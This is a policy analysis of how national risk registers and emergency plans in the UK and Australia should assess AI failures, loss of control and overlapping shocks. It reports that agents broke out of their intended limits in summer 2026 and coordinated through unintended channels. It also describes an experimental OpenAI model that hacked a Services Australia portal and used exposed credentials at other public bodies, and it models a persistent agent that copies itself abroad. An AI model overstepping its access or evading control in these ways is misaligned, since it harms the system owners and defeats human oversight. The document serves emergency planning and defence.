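Loss of control also has no obvious department to lead the response. The energy department leads on power cuts because it already oversees energy, but an AI agent could spread through a cloud company, a hospital and a bank, and its developer could be in another country. A House of Lords Library briefing from January 2026 lists the British bodies that work on the problem. One team at the AI Security Institute designs and tests ways to stop AI from undermining human control, and another funds research on making AI follow human intentions. The Central AI Risk Function coordinates efforts to reduce AI risks. None of these roles involves leading an emergency response.

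Responsibility for AI within government also seems unsettled. Narayan spoke for the science department when he answered an earlier question about loss of control, but made the September statement for the Cabinet Office.

A government could appoint an owner for AI risk without creating a new entry. In *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed eight units inside departments, including one for AI, each with two to six civil servants managing extreme risks day to day. Still, an entry gives an owner more to do than a general instruction to watch a problem. The owner has to write a scenario, defend its scores before experts and describe what the response would need. The UK government also has boards for catastrophic risks, chaired jointly by the Cabinet Office and the lead department. They review the plans of individual sectors and can take problems to the National Security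 Council. If loss of control had no lead department, it isn't clear who would chair its board with the Cabinet Office.

#### Planning for an emergency

The UK's decision to class AI as a chronic risk makes it easier to overlook sudden failures. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) criticised the government for leaving AI out of the acute risks while acknowledging that it could cause both acute and chronic ones. Because chronic risks had been removed from the register, the centre, a British think tank on extreme risks, wanted them assessed promptly, with extreme risks included and a 15 to 25 year outlook. The government took two years to publish its analysis, and the AI entry didn't mention loss of control.

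The centre's criticism doesn't settle whether AI needs its own entry. Its examples of sudden harm were accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation that AI makes worse, and officials could cover all of these by adjusting the entries for existing risks. Its point about the effects of classifying AI as a chronic risk is stronger. The 2023 register listed the capabilities needed to respond to acute risks and described the recovery, but the Chronic Risks Analysis does neither for AI.

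The chronic label hasn't stopped ministers from planning for AI emergencies. Narayan announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological security and the other to build a government team or system for responding to incidents involving AI agents. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) added that cyber and AI specialists were working out how to respond to such incidents. But this work became public after AI agents had broken out of their intended limits that summer, and a risk register is supposed to prompt planning before the first incident.

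#### Stopping the cause

Ending an AI emergency could require powers that no flood or heatwave plan needs. Officials might have to reach a developer at night, find out what its model can do, and make the company withdraw it. In a September 2025 report, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience concluded that ministers lacked the legal authority they would need to intervene in an emergency (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). It proposed letting ministers demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models.

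Other proposals deal with the first hours of an incident. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency could then coordinate containment. Even 24 hours might be too long for a fast-moving agent. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) recommends preparing technical tools in advance, including procedures for shutting down a model and distributing repairs. It also calls for direct channels between experts in different countries, modelled on the Cold War hotlines.

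Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, in an AI emergency. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed similar powers in the House of Lords.

China has gone further by classifying AI incidents alongside other kinds of emergency. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes this classification and a response guide for generative AI services that a national standards committee issued in September 2025. A government can therefore include AI in its emergency system before a national disaster occurs, although a guide for AI services is much narrower than a plan for restoring hospitals and power.

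### Three tests of common-consequence planning

How much of this a country needs depends on how far its generic plans can go. Three cases show where the cause begins to matter:

| Case | What generic plans cover | What the cause changes |
|---|---|---|
| An AI provider goes offline | Manual work, paper records, extra staff, public information | Responders need to know who uses the provider |
| Attackers use AI against several utilities | Water, power and medical care for those affected; ordinary cyber response | More victims at once and less time to react |
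| An AI agent persists after services return | Care for those affected during each outage | Responders must find and stop the agent before reconnecting |

Generic plans can pass these tests only if they exist and work. The National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (March 2026) found that central government didn't fully know how sectors would respond to a solar storm, including whether they would use specific or generic plans. Few exercises had tested the plans. Severe space weather has the same scores on the risk matrix as a digital resilience failure. If officials are unsure how generic plans would work for a risk that has its own entry and owner, they should be cautious about relying on those plans for AI.

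#### An outage at an AI provider

Plans for an ordinary digital outage would cover nearly everything needed if the AI model behind a hospital's booking system and a bank's customer service went offline for two days. Staff would return to telephones and paper, the hospital would postpone less urgent work, and the provider would repair its system without being forced to, because it would want its customers back.

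Officials have no list of who depends on the AI provider, so they can't tell whether ten hospitals or two hundred will need help during an outage. But an operator should have the same information about its cloud and security software, and one survey of essential suppliers could cover them all. An AI outage could fit under the register's existing entry for a digital resilience failure.

A model that stays online but gives wrong answers, as in the faulty update scenario, is harder to deal with because operators have to realise that they should turn it off. They also have to correct the decisions they based on those answers. The plan needs extra instructions for this, but the emergency still ends in the same way, when the supplier restores a working version.

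#### An AI-assisted cyber attack

When attackers use AI to shut down a water company, its customers need bottled water and tankers, as they would after a burst main. The company's engineers disconnect the infected machines, rebuild them and look for the way in. Investigators might also ask an AI developer to close the attackers' account. That would be a new step, but they already make similar requests to web hosting companies. If the attackers are running an open-weight model on their own computers, there is no account to close, and responders have only ordinary cyber defence.

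AI changes the size of the emergency more than the type. A plan that assumes attacks will hit one water company at a time will fail if six lose their systems on the same night, because they will all need the same tankers and the same few specialists. A second entry for the same attack would not add to these resources, so the owner of the risk should revise the existing scenario to include more victims and a shorter warning, and raise the likelihood if the evidence supports it.

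Defenders can also use AI, so accounting for it shouldn't always raise a risk's score. The Cabinet Office reports that two pilot projects using advanced AI helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems. If such work makes successful attacks less likely, the score should fall.

#### An agent that persists

In the third case, an AI agent locks hospital staff out of their records. Engineers restore the system from a backup, but the agent still has working passwords and copies of itself on rented computers abroad. The next morning, it locks the staff out again. Most emergency plans assume that recovery can begin once a service comes back, but here reconnecting too early gives the agent another chance to do damage.

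Responders would have to find out where the agent was running, which passwords it had and whether its developer could stop it, none of which comes up after a storm. They would also have to decide how long the agent must be inactive before they could declare the emergency over. The end would be harder to see than the end of a flood, because an agent that has stopped acting may still have a copy running somewhere else.

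Shutting down a data centre to stop the agent might make the emergency worse, because it could also stop every hospital and payment system that used the building. Sobel's amendment also covers individual AI systems. Shutting down a single system would usually do less damage, but responders would need to know which one to turn off. Officials would need to weigh this choice in advance with the data centre operators.

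A sceptic could reply that human hackers also hide in computer systems and come back after defenders think they have gone. Cyber teams already know how to change every password and rebuild the affected machines. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this view, since the company dealt with the agents without a national emergency plan. Ordinary cyber response may well be enough for an agent that defenders can contain within one company.

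An incident is difficult to manage when the AI agent controls computers that neither its victims nor its developer can reach. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study commissioned by the British government, argues that ordinary cyber defences are essential but may be insufficient. Containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. The study also found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

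The incidents of summer 2026 are only partial evidence that this could happen. In one, according to Narayan, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through channels nobody had intended them to use. All the incidents began in testing or development environments, some with safeguards deliberately reduced. Narayan said existing security practices and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented them. He also said the affected organisations had met the cyber security standards in their jurisdictions. The controls that could have prevented the harm were therefore largely in the hands of the people running the agents, and other organisations, such as hospitals, can't apply those controls themselves.

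### Which events should have their own entry

These cases favour a mixed design, in which assessors adjust the scores of most existing risks to account for AI and give a few AI events their own entries. A simple rule would be to create an entry when an event is credible and the owner of the closest existing risk couldn't end it with current plans, powers and contacts.

Under the older British rules for new risks, officials checked whether a risk had new consequences and was more likely than similar entries. A persistent AI agent that shut down hospitals could meet neither criterion, because a digital resilience failure already covers the lost services and is probably more likely. Officials would reject the scenario even though they had no plan to end such an incident. The government should add a question about whether they have one.

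The 2026 register offers a precedent for separating events with similar effects. It has one entry for the failure of water infrastructure and another for a cyber attack on it. Both leave people without water, but the cyber attack requires specialists to remove the attacker as well as engineers to repair the system.

Applied to the main AI scenarios, the rule gives these results:

| Event | Where it belongs | Why |
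|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted cyber attack | Factor in the cyber attack entries | Existing teams can respond, if they prepare for more victims |
| Biological attack planned with AI | Factor in the biological attack entry | The medical response depends on the disease |
| AI disinformation after a terrorist attack | Factor in the terrorism entries | It is part of the aftermath of an existing risk |
| Outage or faulty update at an AI provider | Linked scenario under digital resilience failure | Similar losses, with some extra instructions |
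| Agent that persists after services return | Separate entry | The owner must stop something outside the affected organisations |
| Gradual decline in human oversight | Chronic Risks Analysis | There is no single event to respond to |
| Human extinction through loss of control | Specialist AI register | It doesn't pass the tests of credibility for the next five years |

The register already uses linked scenarios for floods, where tidal, river and surface-water flooding share a number but have separate scores. An AI provider outage could be linked to an ordinary digital outage in the same way. Officials could then compare the two without treating them as unrelated risks.

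Whether loss of control should be labelled a chronic risk also depends on whether it is gradual or sudden. The House of Lords Library describes a passive form, in which people stop supervising AI properly because its decisions are too fast or complex or because they trust it too much, and an active form, in which an AI system undermines human control. Passive loss of control can build up over years, so it belongs among the chronic risks. A specific incident of active loss of control has a beginning and needs an emergency response, so it belongs on the matrix.

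A scenario involving a persistent agent still has to pass the credibility tests before officials score it. If they found that current systems couldn't survive outside their developers' control for more than a few hours, they could keep the scenario under review without scoring it. They should still name an owner for it and decide what evidence would lead them to score it, such as an agent copying itself to outside computers and resisting removal for several days.

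### Counting each event once

To avoid double-counting, officials need a consistent way to assign each event to one entry. The Federation of American Scientists recommends asking whether the actor in a policy proposal is a human, a human working with AI or an AI system itself. Officials can ask the same question about events in a register. If a person intended the harm, the event counts as an attack, even if AI carried out most of it. If an AI system broke or gave wrong answers, the event counts as a technical failure. If the system kept pursuing a goal despite its operators' efforts to stop it, the event counts as loss of control.

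Some events would still fit more than one entry. For example, a criminal might release an AI agent to steal money, and the agent might then ignore every command to stop. Arresting the criminal wouldn't end the emergency, so officials should assign this event to loss of control. The owner of the cyber attack risk could mention the event but leave it out of that risk's likelihood score.

When the government creates a new entry, it should subtract the event's probability from the entry that used to cover it. Suppose officials put the chance of a digital resilience failure at 10% over five years, and two percentage points of that come from persistent agents. If they add a new entry at 2% but leave the old one at 10%, the total appears to be 12%. They should reduce the old entry to 8%. The old entry would still score 4 and the new one would score 3, so the correction wouldn't be visible on the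 matrix. Officials therefore need to keep the percentages as well as the scores.

Each owner could also record two likelihoods, one with current AI and one without it. The owner of a cyber attack risk might write 12% and 7%. The second figure would be hypothetical, but the gap would show how much of the risk the owner attributes to AI. A central team could then look for inconsistent assumptions, such as one owner expecting rapid progress in AI and another expecting almost none. It could also catch cases where every owner leaves AI out because someone else is supposed to be covering it.

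Some double-counting would do little harm, because the matrix plots risks separately without adding them together, and a hospital can use the same generator in a storm or an AI failure. Double-counting matters more when ministers add up probabilities or divide money according to the number of entries. They can avoid it by keeping careful records, whereas improvising a plan to stop an AI agent during an emergency would be much harder.

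## How should a government assess an AI failure that coincides with other shocks?

A faulty AI model could disrupt hospitals and water companies during a flood, when they already need every spare engineer and generator. The flood and the AI failure would be concurrent shocks, meaning serious events that overlap and draw on the same limited response capacity, whether or not one caused the other. The chance that two particular unconnected emergencies overlap is usually too small to matter on a risk matrix. But if one makes the other more likely, the chance can be high enough to rate, so officials need to know what connects two events before they estimate the chance that they overlap.

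### Four kinds of overlap

| Kind | What connects the events | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Coincidence | Nothing | A supplier releases a faulty AI model during a flood |
| Cascade | One event causes the next | A power cut stops the data centre that runs a hospital's AI model |
| Common cause | The same thing causes both | A heatwave overheats the data centre and fills the hospital |
| Exploitation | An adversary chooses the moment | A hostile state uses AI to attack water companies during a flood |

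The connection between the shocks affects which preventive measures would work, as well as how likely the shocks are to coincide. Better backup power at the data centre would break the cascade in the table, but it wouldn't deter a hostile state that was waiting for a flood.

British officials have used a simpler division, which appears in an older version of the national method that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has published. "Linked" risks share a cause or one causes the other, as when a storm brings river flooding. "Compound" risks have separate causes, but one makes the other worse, as when heavy snow falls during a fuel shortage. Exploitation doesn't fit neatly into either group, because a hostile state that attacks during a flood already has a motive, but the flood determines when it attacks. Officials listed both kinds in the summary of each risk but didn't score the combinations.

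### What the matrix leaves out

No point on the UK matrix represents a flood and an AI outage together, so the chart can't show how likely they are to overlap or how much worse each would make the other. Unless told otherwise, a risk owner scoring a single scenario will probably assume that ambulances, engineers and ministers are free to respond. The matrix also doesn't show the risk that attackers will time an attack to exploit another shock, because the likelihood score for an attack covers a two-year period and doesn't single out the few days when the attack would do the most damage.

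Officials can place some cascades and common-cause failures on the risk matrix by treating each as a single event. The UK government warns that a national power outage could have a "domino effect" on water, communications and transport, and the risk's owner can count those losses in its impact score. The entry for a digital resilience failure already works this way. But a hospital can't tell from the score which of these losses would affect it first, or whether an AI outage could set off the same chain of failures.

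The eight "linked scenarios" in the 2026 register are probably alternative versions of individual risks rather than combinations of shocks. The government's guide gives the number without explaining the term. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) added lettered scenarios to a risk, such as 51a and 51b for flooding, when these would have substantially different effects or need significantly different planning. On the 2026 matrix, five risks have lettered versions, which together add eight entries, matching the number of linked scenarios. None of these entries appears to rate the chance that two different shocks overlap.

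In March 2026 an MP asked how well the UK was protected against extreme weather, a cyber attack and supply chain disruption happening at the same time. Jarvis replied that policy makers "are encouraged" to identify linked and compounding risks at every update, according to Parallel Parliament. He was firmer on chronic risks, which he said owners "must" take into account. He didn't say how the country would cope with all three events at once.

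### A cascade in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, a local voltage problem led to a blackout across mainland Spain and Portugal, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European electricity grid operators. Investigators did not identify AI as a cause, but the blackout shows how quickly a cascade can spread and how different its later stages can be from its start.

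Generators help keep voltage down by absorbing reactive power. They also disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high. In Spain, each disconnection removed some of that absorption, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz |
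| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnected across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | Spain lost its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco |

The three losses of generation totalled 2,010 megawatts, about 8% of the 25,638 megawatts of demand that Spain then lost, according to the trade site Digital Substation. The grid's automatic defences cut off some customers, but this couldn't stop a blackout caused by excessive voltage. Staff had other equipment for lowering the voltage but had to connect it by hand. They had connected about 58% of its capacity by 12:32 and had no time to connect the rest.

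ENTSO-E (2026) found that several factors combined to cause the blackout, including grid oscillations, gaps in voltage control and differences in how well generators could stabilise the system. An assessor who examined each factor separately could have missed the risk that together they would cause a blackout.

After the power went out, the cascade slowed and spread to other services. RIPE's *Iberia blackout* (2025), a presentation to internet network operators, reports that mobile data lasted about two hours and calls about four. Petrol stations couldn't work and traffic jams blocked the roads, so tankers couldn't refill generators, and some generators ran dry. Staff at a small data centre in Madrid took fuel from their own cars and had 20 minutes' worth left when the power returned.

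During the blackout in Portugal, people used mobile networks more just as the backup batteries and generators were running down, according to *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, an article from GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body. Hospitals, the water supply and the main internet networks kept working, although hospitals suspended routine operations (Power Technology, 2025). Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. A longer blackout would have put more of those services at risk.

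Many of the organisations that struggled had prepared for a power cut. An inspector checking them one at a time would have found a generator at each, but might not have noticed that they all depended on the same fuel deliveries. Hospitals that fall back on telephones and extra staff when an AI model fails could have a similar problem, because a power cut might disable the telephones.

### The chance of a coincidence

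Officials can estimate the chance of an accidental overlap from the likelihood and duration of each event. Suppose, for illustration, that over five years there is a 10% chance of an AI-related outage that lasts 30 days and a 15% chance of a flood emergency that lasts 60 days. The chance that both happen at some point in the five years is 10% times 15%, or 1.5%. The chance that they overlap is lower, because the flood could come in the first year and the outage in the fourth.

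For the two to overlap, the flood has to start either in the 60 days before the outage begins or during the outage's own 30 days. That makes a window of 90 days, which is the sum of the two durations. For rare, independent events, the expected number of overlaps is therefore about:

rate A × rate B × (duration A + duration B) × period

A 10% chance over five years corresponds to an average rate of about 0.021 outages a year, and a 15% chance to about 0.0325 floods a year. Ninety days is 0.247 years. The calculation is then:

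0.021 × 0.0325 × 0.247 × 5 ≈ 0.00084

For events this rare, the expected number of overlaps is almost the same as the chance of one, so the chance is 0.084%, or roughly 1 in 1,200. That falls in the UK's lowest likelihood band, which is below 0.2%. The mistaken figure of 1.5% was about 18 times too high and would have scored 3 for likelihood.

More pessimistic assumptions about timing make little difference. The chance would be about 0.17% if both emergencies lasted twice as long, and about 0.15% if both could happen only in the same six winter months. It would reach 0.2% only if the two durations added up to about seven months, which is possible if officials count a long recovery as part of the emergency.

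The result is less reassuring when officials count every emergency that could overlap with an AI outage. Suppose the country faces 25 independent risks, each as likely and as long-lasting as the flood. If the AI outage happens, there is about an 18% chance that at least one of them overlaps with it. The chance of an AI outage overlapping with another emergency within five years is then nearly 2%, which scores 3. Officials can reasonably leave any one of these coincidences off the matrix, but they can't assume that the emergency services will have only the AI failure to deal with.

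### When one event makes the other more likely

Geopolitical crises and cyber attacks are unlikely to be independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a serious crisis during the assessment period, and a 30% chance that such a crisis would bring an AI-enabled attack on essential services. Because the 30% already assumes a crisis, the chance of both is 5% × 30%, or 1.5%, which scores 3.

This combination is about 18 times as likely as the flood and the AI outage overlapping, even though the crisis is only a third as likely as the flood. The difference comes from the dependence between the two events, and changing that one number can change the score:

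| Chance that the crisis brings an attack | Chance of both | UK likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 2 |
| 30% | 1.5% | 3 |
| 80% | 4% | 3 |

A combination of events cannot be more likely than its least likely event. If a crisis has a 5% chance, the chance of a crisis and an attack together would be 5% even if every crisis brought an attack. Officials can use this limit to discard many combinations quickly, since any pair that includes an event with a chance below 0.2% also has a chance below 0.2%.

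If the owner of the cyber attack risk has already counted such attacks, officials need only estimate the extra harm they would do because the country was already in a crisis.

#### Estimating the dependence

The evidence for dependence varies with the kind of overlap. For a cascade, engineers can disconnect a service in a test and record what else stops and how soon. For a common cause such as a heatwave, they can compare weather records with the temperatures at which data centres and power equipment begin to fail.

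To estimate how likely an adversary is to exploit a crisis, a government needs intelligence about adversaries and a study of how they behaved in past crises. In *Strategic surprise in the 21st century*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), Coyne, Bassi and colleagues (2026) point to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which combined military operations with cyber attacks on infrastructure and pressure on Europe's energy supplies. One war isn't enough to estimate a probability, but it is a strong reason not to treat crises and cyber attacks as independent.

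Britain's National Cyber Security Centre handled 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May 2026. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said that three-quarters of the attacks on such infrastructure over the past year could be traced to hostile states, Computer Weekly reported. States may have political reasons to time an attack, but these figures don't show how many attacks followed a crisis. The timing of a single attack is also hard to interpret. According to TechRound, attackers hit a Polish heat and power plant and several renewable generators just after Christmas. They may have chosen winter because losing heat is especially dangerous then, or they may have had another reason for the date.

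Where records are thin, officials can ask experts for the conditional chance directly, for example, "If this crisis began tomorrow, how likely is an AI-enabled attack on the water supply within 90 days?" This is easier to think about than the chance of both events in an unspecified year. The answer can be rough, because if the chance of a crisis is 5%, any answer from 20% to almost 100% gives a score of 3.

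### How overlap increases the harm

Two emergencies that draw on the same crews and equipment can do more harm together than they would separately. Suppose a region has 100 mobile generators. A flood requires 70 of them, and power cuts during an AI outage require 60. The region can handle either emergency alone, but if they overlap, 30 sites go without a generator.

The shortage can also raise the impact score. Suppose each emergency would kill 90 people on its own. Adding the two estimates gives 180 deaths, which still scores 3 on the UK scale. If the lack of generators and the delays to ambulances caused another 60 deaths, the total would be 240, which scores 4.

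The UK government warns that a water outage may overwhelm standard procedures if it affects hundreds of thousands of customers or lasts for weeks. An AI-enabled attack on several water companies during a flood could reach that point much sooner, because many of the tankers would already be in use and some of the roads would be blocked.

Communications are a particular weakness because every other part of the response depends on them. If an AI model fails, controllers can direct ambulances by telephone, but they lose that option if mobile calls stop working four hours into a power cut, as happened in Spain. A hospital could pass separate tests of each failure and still be unable to manage both at once.

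An AI failure and another shock may require decisions from the same senior officials and ministers, who are harder to replace than generators. In the faulty-update scenario, someone had to decide within about six hours whether to order every operator to switch off the AI model. During a flood, the same people might be deciding which towns to evacuate. Coyne and colleagues argue that when several shocks arrive together, the bottleneck is often coordination, because governments have plenty of information but can't combine it and make decisions fast enough. They recommend agreeing in advance which decisions officials can take without waiting for ministers, and regularly rehearsing these arrangements.

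### Do ranked lists hide the connections?

In a March 2026 ASPI report, Coyne and colleagues criticise risk registers in general, saying that ranking risks draws attention to "risk items over risk interactions" and produces "lists, not pathways". Two moderate risks that belong to different departments could together overwhelm the government, even though neither ranks near the top.

*Preparing Australia for a future of overlapping risk*, an article in The Strategist on ASPI's work, gives an example from farming. If fertiliser or farm chemicals run short, farmers may switch to methods that use more machinery and therefore more diesel, which would worsen any existing diesel shortage. A department that looked only at fertiliser, or only at fuel, could easily miss this.

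The ASPI report gives better evidence for its criticism of slow coordination than for its criticism of ranking risks. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, American agencies held relevant information but had not put it together. A ranked list didn't necessarily cause that failure, and the report doesn't compare governments that rank risks with governments that don't. The report also accepts that a government with limited money has to set priorities. Its criticism is a good reason to add connections between risks to a register, but a weak reason to abandon the scores.

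Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) studied the most extreme combinations of shocks in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, for the UN disaster risk office (UNDRR) and the International Science Council. They asked experts which of 302 recognised hazards could escalate into a global catastrophe, and used 254 of the responses. The ten hazards that experts most agreed could do so included pandemics, international armed conflict, infrastructure disruption and hazards from internet-connected devices.

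The list of 302 hazards did not include AI. Respondents named AI and climate change as missing items that could create or amplify other hazards. The results were also consistent with the view that global catastrophes would come from combinations of hazards and vulnerabilities rather than from single hazards. According to Stauffer and colleagues, hazards that escalate tend to exceed the response capacity governments have built.

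These findings can help officials choose which connections to examine, but not how to score them. The survey measured how many people thought a hazard could escalate (all 26 who gave an answer on armed conflict did), but not how likely escalation was. The study also concerned disasters that might kill at least 10% of humanity or permanently change its future, far beyond the thousand or so deaths at the top of the UK scale.

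### Too many combinations to assess?

An obvious objection to assessing risks in combination is that there are too many combinations to assess. A register with 95 entries has 4,465 possible pairs and 138,415 groups of three. A team that assessed one pair every working day would need about 18 years to finish the pairs, and by then the technology and the risks would have changed. Officials would also have to invent most of the numbers used in these assessments.

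This is a good argument against assessing every combination, but a government doesn't need to assess them all. It can discard pairs in which one event is extremely unlikely, then look for pairs that have a specific reason to happen together or that involve the same serious shortage. It can examine the remaining pairs in three main ways.

#### A few chosen combinations

Officials could write detailed scenarios for a few pairs of shocks that happen together. Good candidates involving AI would be an AI-enabled attack on utilities during a geopolitical crisis, and a heatwave that stops data centres while hospitals are full. Coyne and colleagues want every major national security exercise in Australia to include several shocks at once, and to measure success by how much faster agencies reach decisions together.

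UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025) includes "combined events" as one of its seven themes and scores each scenario from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact. The national register could treat a few AI combinations in the same way, but organisations may then prepare only for the combinations that officials happened to choose.

#### Dependency maps

A dependency map records which services rely on which suppliers, and it is the best of the three methods for finding cascades and common causes. For AI, it would show which hospitals, banks and utilities use the same model, and which data centres and power lines that model depends on. It wouldn't show when an adversary might attack. A detailed map would also be valuable to that adversary, so the government would have to protect it.

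A map can also be wrong. In Spain, many generators had protection settings that differed from the requirements or didn't suit the grid's needs, so a map based on the official rules would have shown a safer system than the real one. *Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems* (Logan, Rachunok and colleagues, 2026) argues that conventional engineering methods fail to capture cascading consequences, and sets out a research agenda for better ones. Officials should therefore test the most important connections.

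#### Capacity tests that ignore the cause

In a capacity test, officials ask how much an organisation could lose before it stopped working, without specifying the cause of the loss. They might ask a region to manage for three days with no mobile calls, half its usual fuel deliveries and its senior staff busy elsewhere. Such a test could have exposed the fuel problem in Spain even if nobody had predicted a voltage surge. It is also useful for the many coincidences that are each too rare to score.

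The method works without probabilities, so ministers can't use it to decide how much to spend on a particular threat. It would also miss a problem that depends on the cause, such as an AI agent that attacks again when a hospital reconnects its systems.

Capacity tests are the best place to start, because officials can run them before agreeing on how likely an AI failure is. Any shortages found would show which suppliers to map first. Officials could then score the likelihood of only the few combinations where they have evidence that one event would trigger the other.

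## What can a country do without a national risk assessment?

Australia has detailed arrangements for running a crisis, but it has not published a list that compares its national risks. An official there can look up which minister leads the response to a cyber attack, but not whether an AI failure is more likely than a severe bushfire season, or would do more harm. A government in this position can use another country's risk scores, rely on reviews of single sectors, survey experts, or learn from incidents after they happen. Each of these helps with part of the problem, but none shows how AI compares with all the other risks the country has to prepare for.

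### How Australia organises its crisis response

The central document is the *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework* (2024) from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), which coordinates the rest of the federal government. For each hazard on its list, PM&C names a lead minister, a coordinating agency and a senior official, and the responsible agencies write national plans. States and territories respond first to emergencies within their borders. The federal government helps when a crisis is too big for one state or affects several.

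PM&C defines a crisis as a "natural, human-induced or technology-caused" event that needs an immediate federal response outside normal arrangements. A faulty AI model that stopped hospitals and water companies in several states would qualify. One that set off a stock market crash probably wouldn't, because the framework isn't meant for financial and economic crises. The framework covers who acts in an emergency, but not prevention or risk reduction.

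The list of hazards grew from 10 in 2020 to 14 in September 2024. According to ANAO, the national audit office, officials added space weather in 2021 because they had identified it as a risk to critical infrastructure. They added cyber incidents in 2023, after a review of significant incidents found that roles and responsibilities weren't clearly defined. The next version, in September 2025, contained only minor administrative updates, according to PM&C.

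AI in general has no lead minister under these arrangements. Many AI failures would count as cyber incidents, which PM&C defines as "unwanted or unexpected" events that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. That definition doesn't require a human attacker, so it covers an AI agent that breaks into a database by itself. It's less clear whether the definition covers a model that runs normally but gives ambulance controllers bad advice.

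If a hazard isn't on the list, PM&C works with the National Emergency Management Agency (NEMA) to find a coordinating agency, based on where the consequences mainly fall. They also work together when several events coincide, or when PM&C can't clearly identify the hazard. This rule is sensible for a failure that mostly affects one sector. A faulty model update that disrupted banks, hospitals and power companies on the same morning would be harder to assign. Officials might spend the first hours choosing a coordinating agency, when someone needs to order operators to switch the model off.

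### What the auditors found

ANAO concluded that the 2024 framework was "largely appropriate". It audited the written coordination arrangements and how officials revised them, but not how well they worked in a real emergency. Several of its detailed findings suggest that Australia would have trouble spotting a new kind of risk.

The federal government carries out threat and security risk assessments, but the auditors found no evidence that officials considered them as part of the crisis framework. PM&C's own 2023 review had found no centralised process to ensure that planning dealt systematically with critical hazards and risks. If Australia has a classified national assessment, as Britain does, these findings suggest it had little influence on crisis arrangements up to 2024.

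Officials had also done little thinking about future crises. For the 2023 review, PM&C held two workshops with senior officials from about 20 agencies. One covered a concurrent, catastrophic, cross-sector crisis, which is close to the worst AI scenarios. ANAO found limited records of that workshop and no evidence of how anyone had analysed what the participants said. PM&C told the auditors that a committee of senior officials did the longer-term scanning for threats, but that committee didn't meet between December 2019 and June 2023. ANAO recommended making scenario planning a regular part of updates to the framework, and PM&C agreed.

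National exercises had mainly simulated natural disasters. Since 2022 NEMA has added complications such as mass power outages and supply chain problems, which would be useful practice for an AI failure. By July 2024, almost a third of the published national plans had not been updated for more than three years. ANAO warned that overlapping crises could overwhelm the government's capacity, including its senior staff, and neither PM&C nor NEMA had documented that risk.

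### The break-in at Services Australia

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it didn't plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes a company statement saying that OpenAI expected the model to use published statistics.

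The model had difficulty finding the figure. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. Between about 4am and 5am on 19 June, eastern Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. (The Prime Minister gave the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States.) The model found a way to run commands on the portal's server through the public reporting page, without an account or password.

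It then ran commands, read internal files and source code, retrieved aggregate statistics and wrote files to the server. OpenAI said the agent was still trying to find the spending figure. This was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026).

OpenAI's models had also visited three other public bodies, with less clear-cut results:

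| Body | What the models did |
|---|---|
| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Used credentials that a public mapping tool supplies to any browser, and received configuration data and operational logs |
| Victorian Department of Health | Found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve reporting settings and aggregate survey statistics |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Downloaded statistics that appear to have been public, and failed to get past access controls |

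OpenAI said it had found no access to any individual's medical or crime records. In the Victorian case, it said it was unclear how much of the information should have been accessible. Some of these actions might be called resourceful research if a person did them, so a law that requires companies to report such incidents will have to distinguish research from a break-in.

#### How long it took to reach the Prime Minister

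Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in Parliament.

| Date | Event | Days after the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
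| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the weakness exists | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator are told | 92 |
| 23 September | The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 96 |

OpenAI found the incident only because the Hugging Face break-in in July prompted it to search billions of earlier training and test runs. Without that search, Australia might never have heard about it.

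The email arrived at 2.42am on a Thursday in an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, in a daily check. They spent the following week confirming the weakness, fixing it and telling their superiors.

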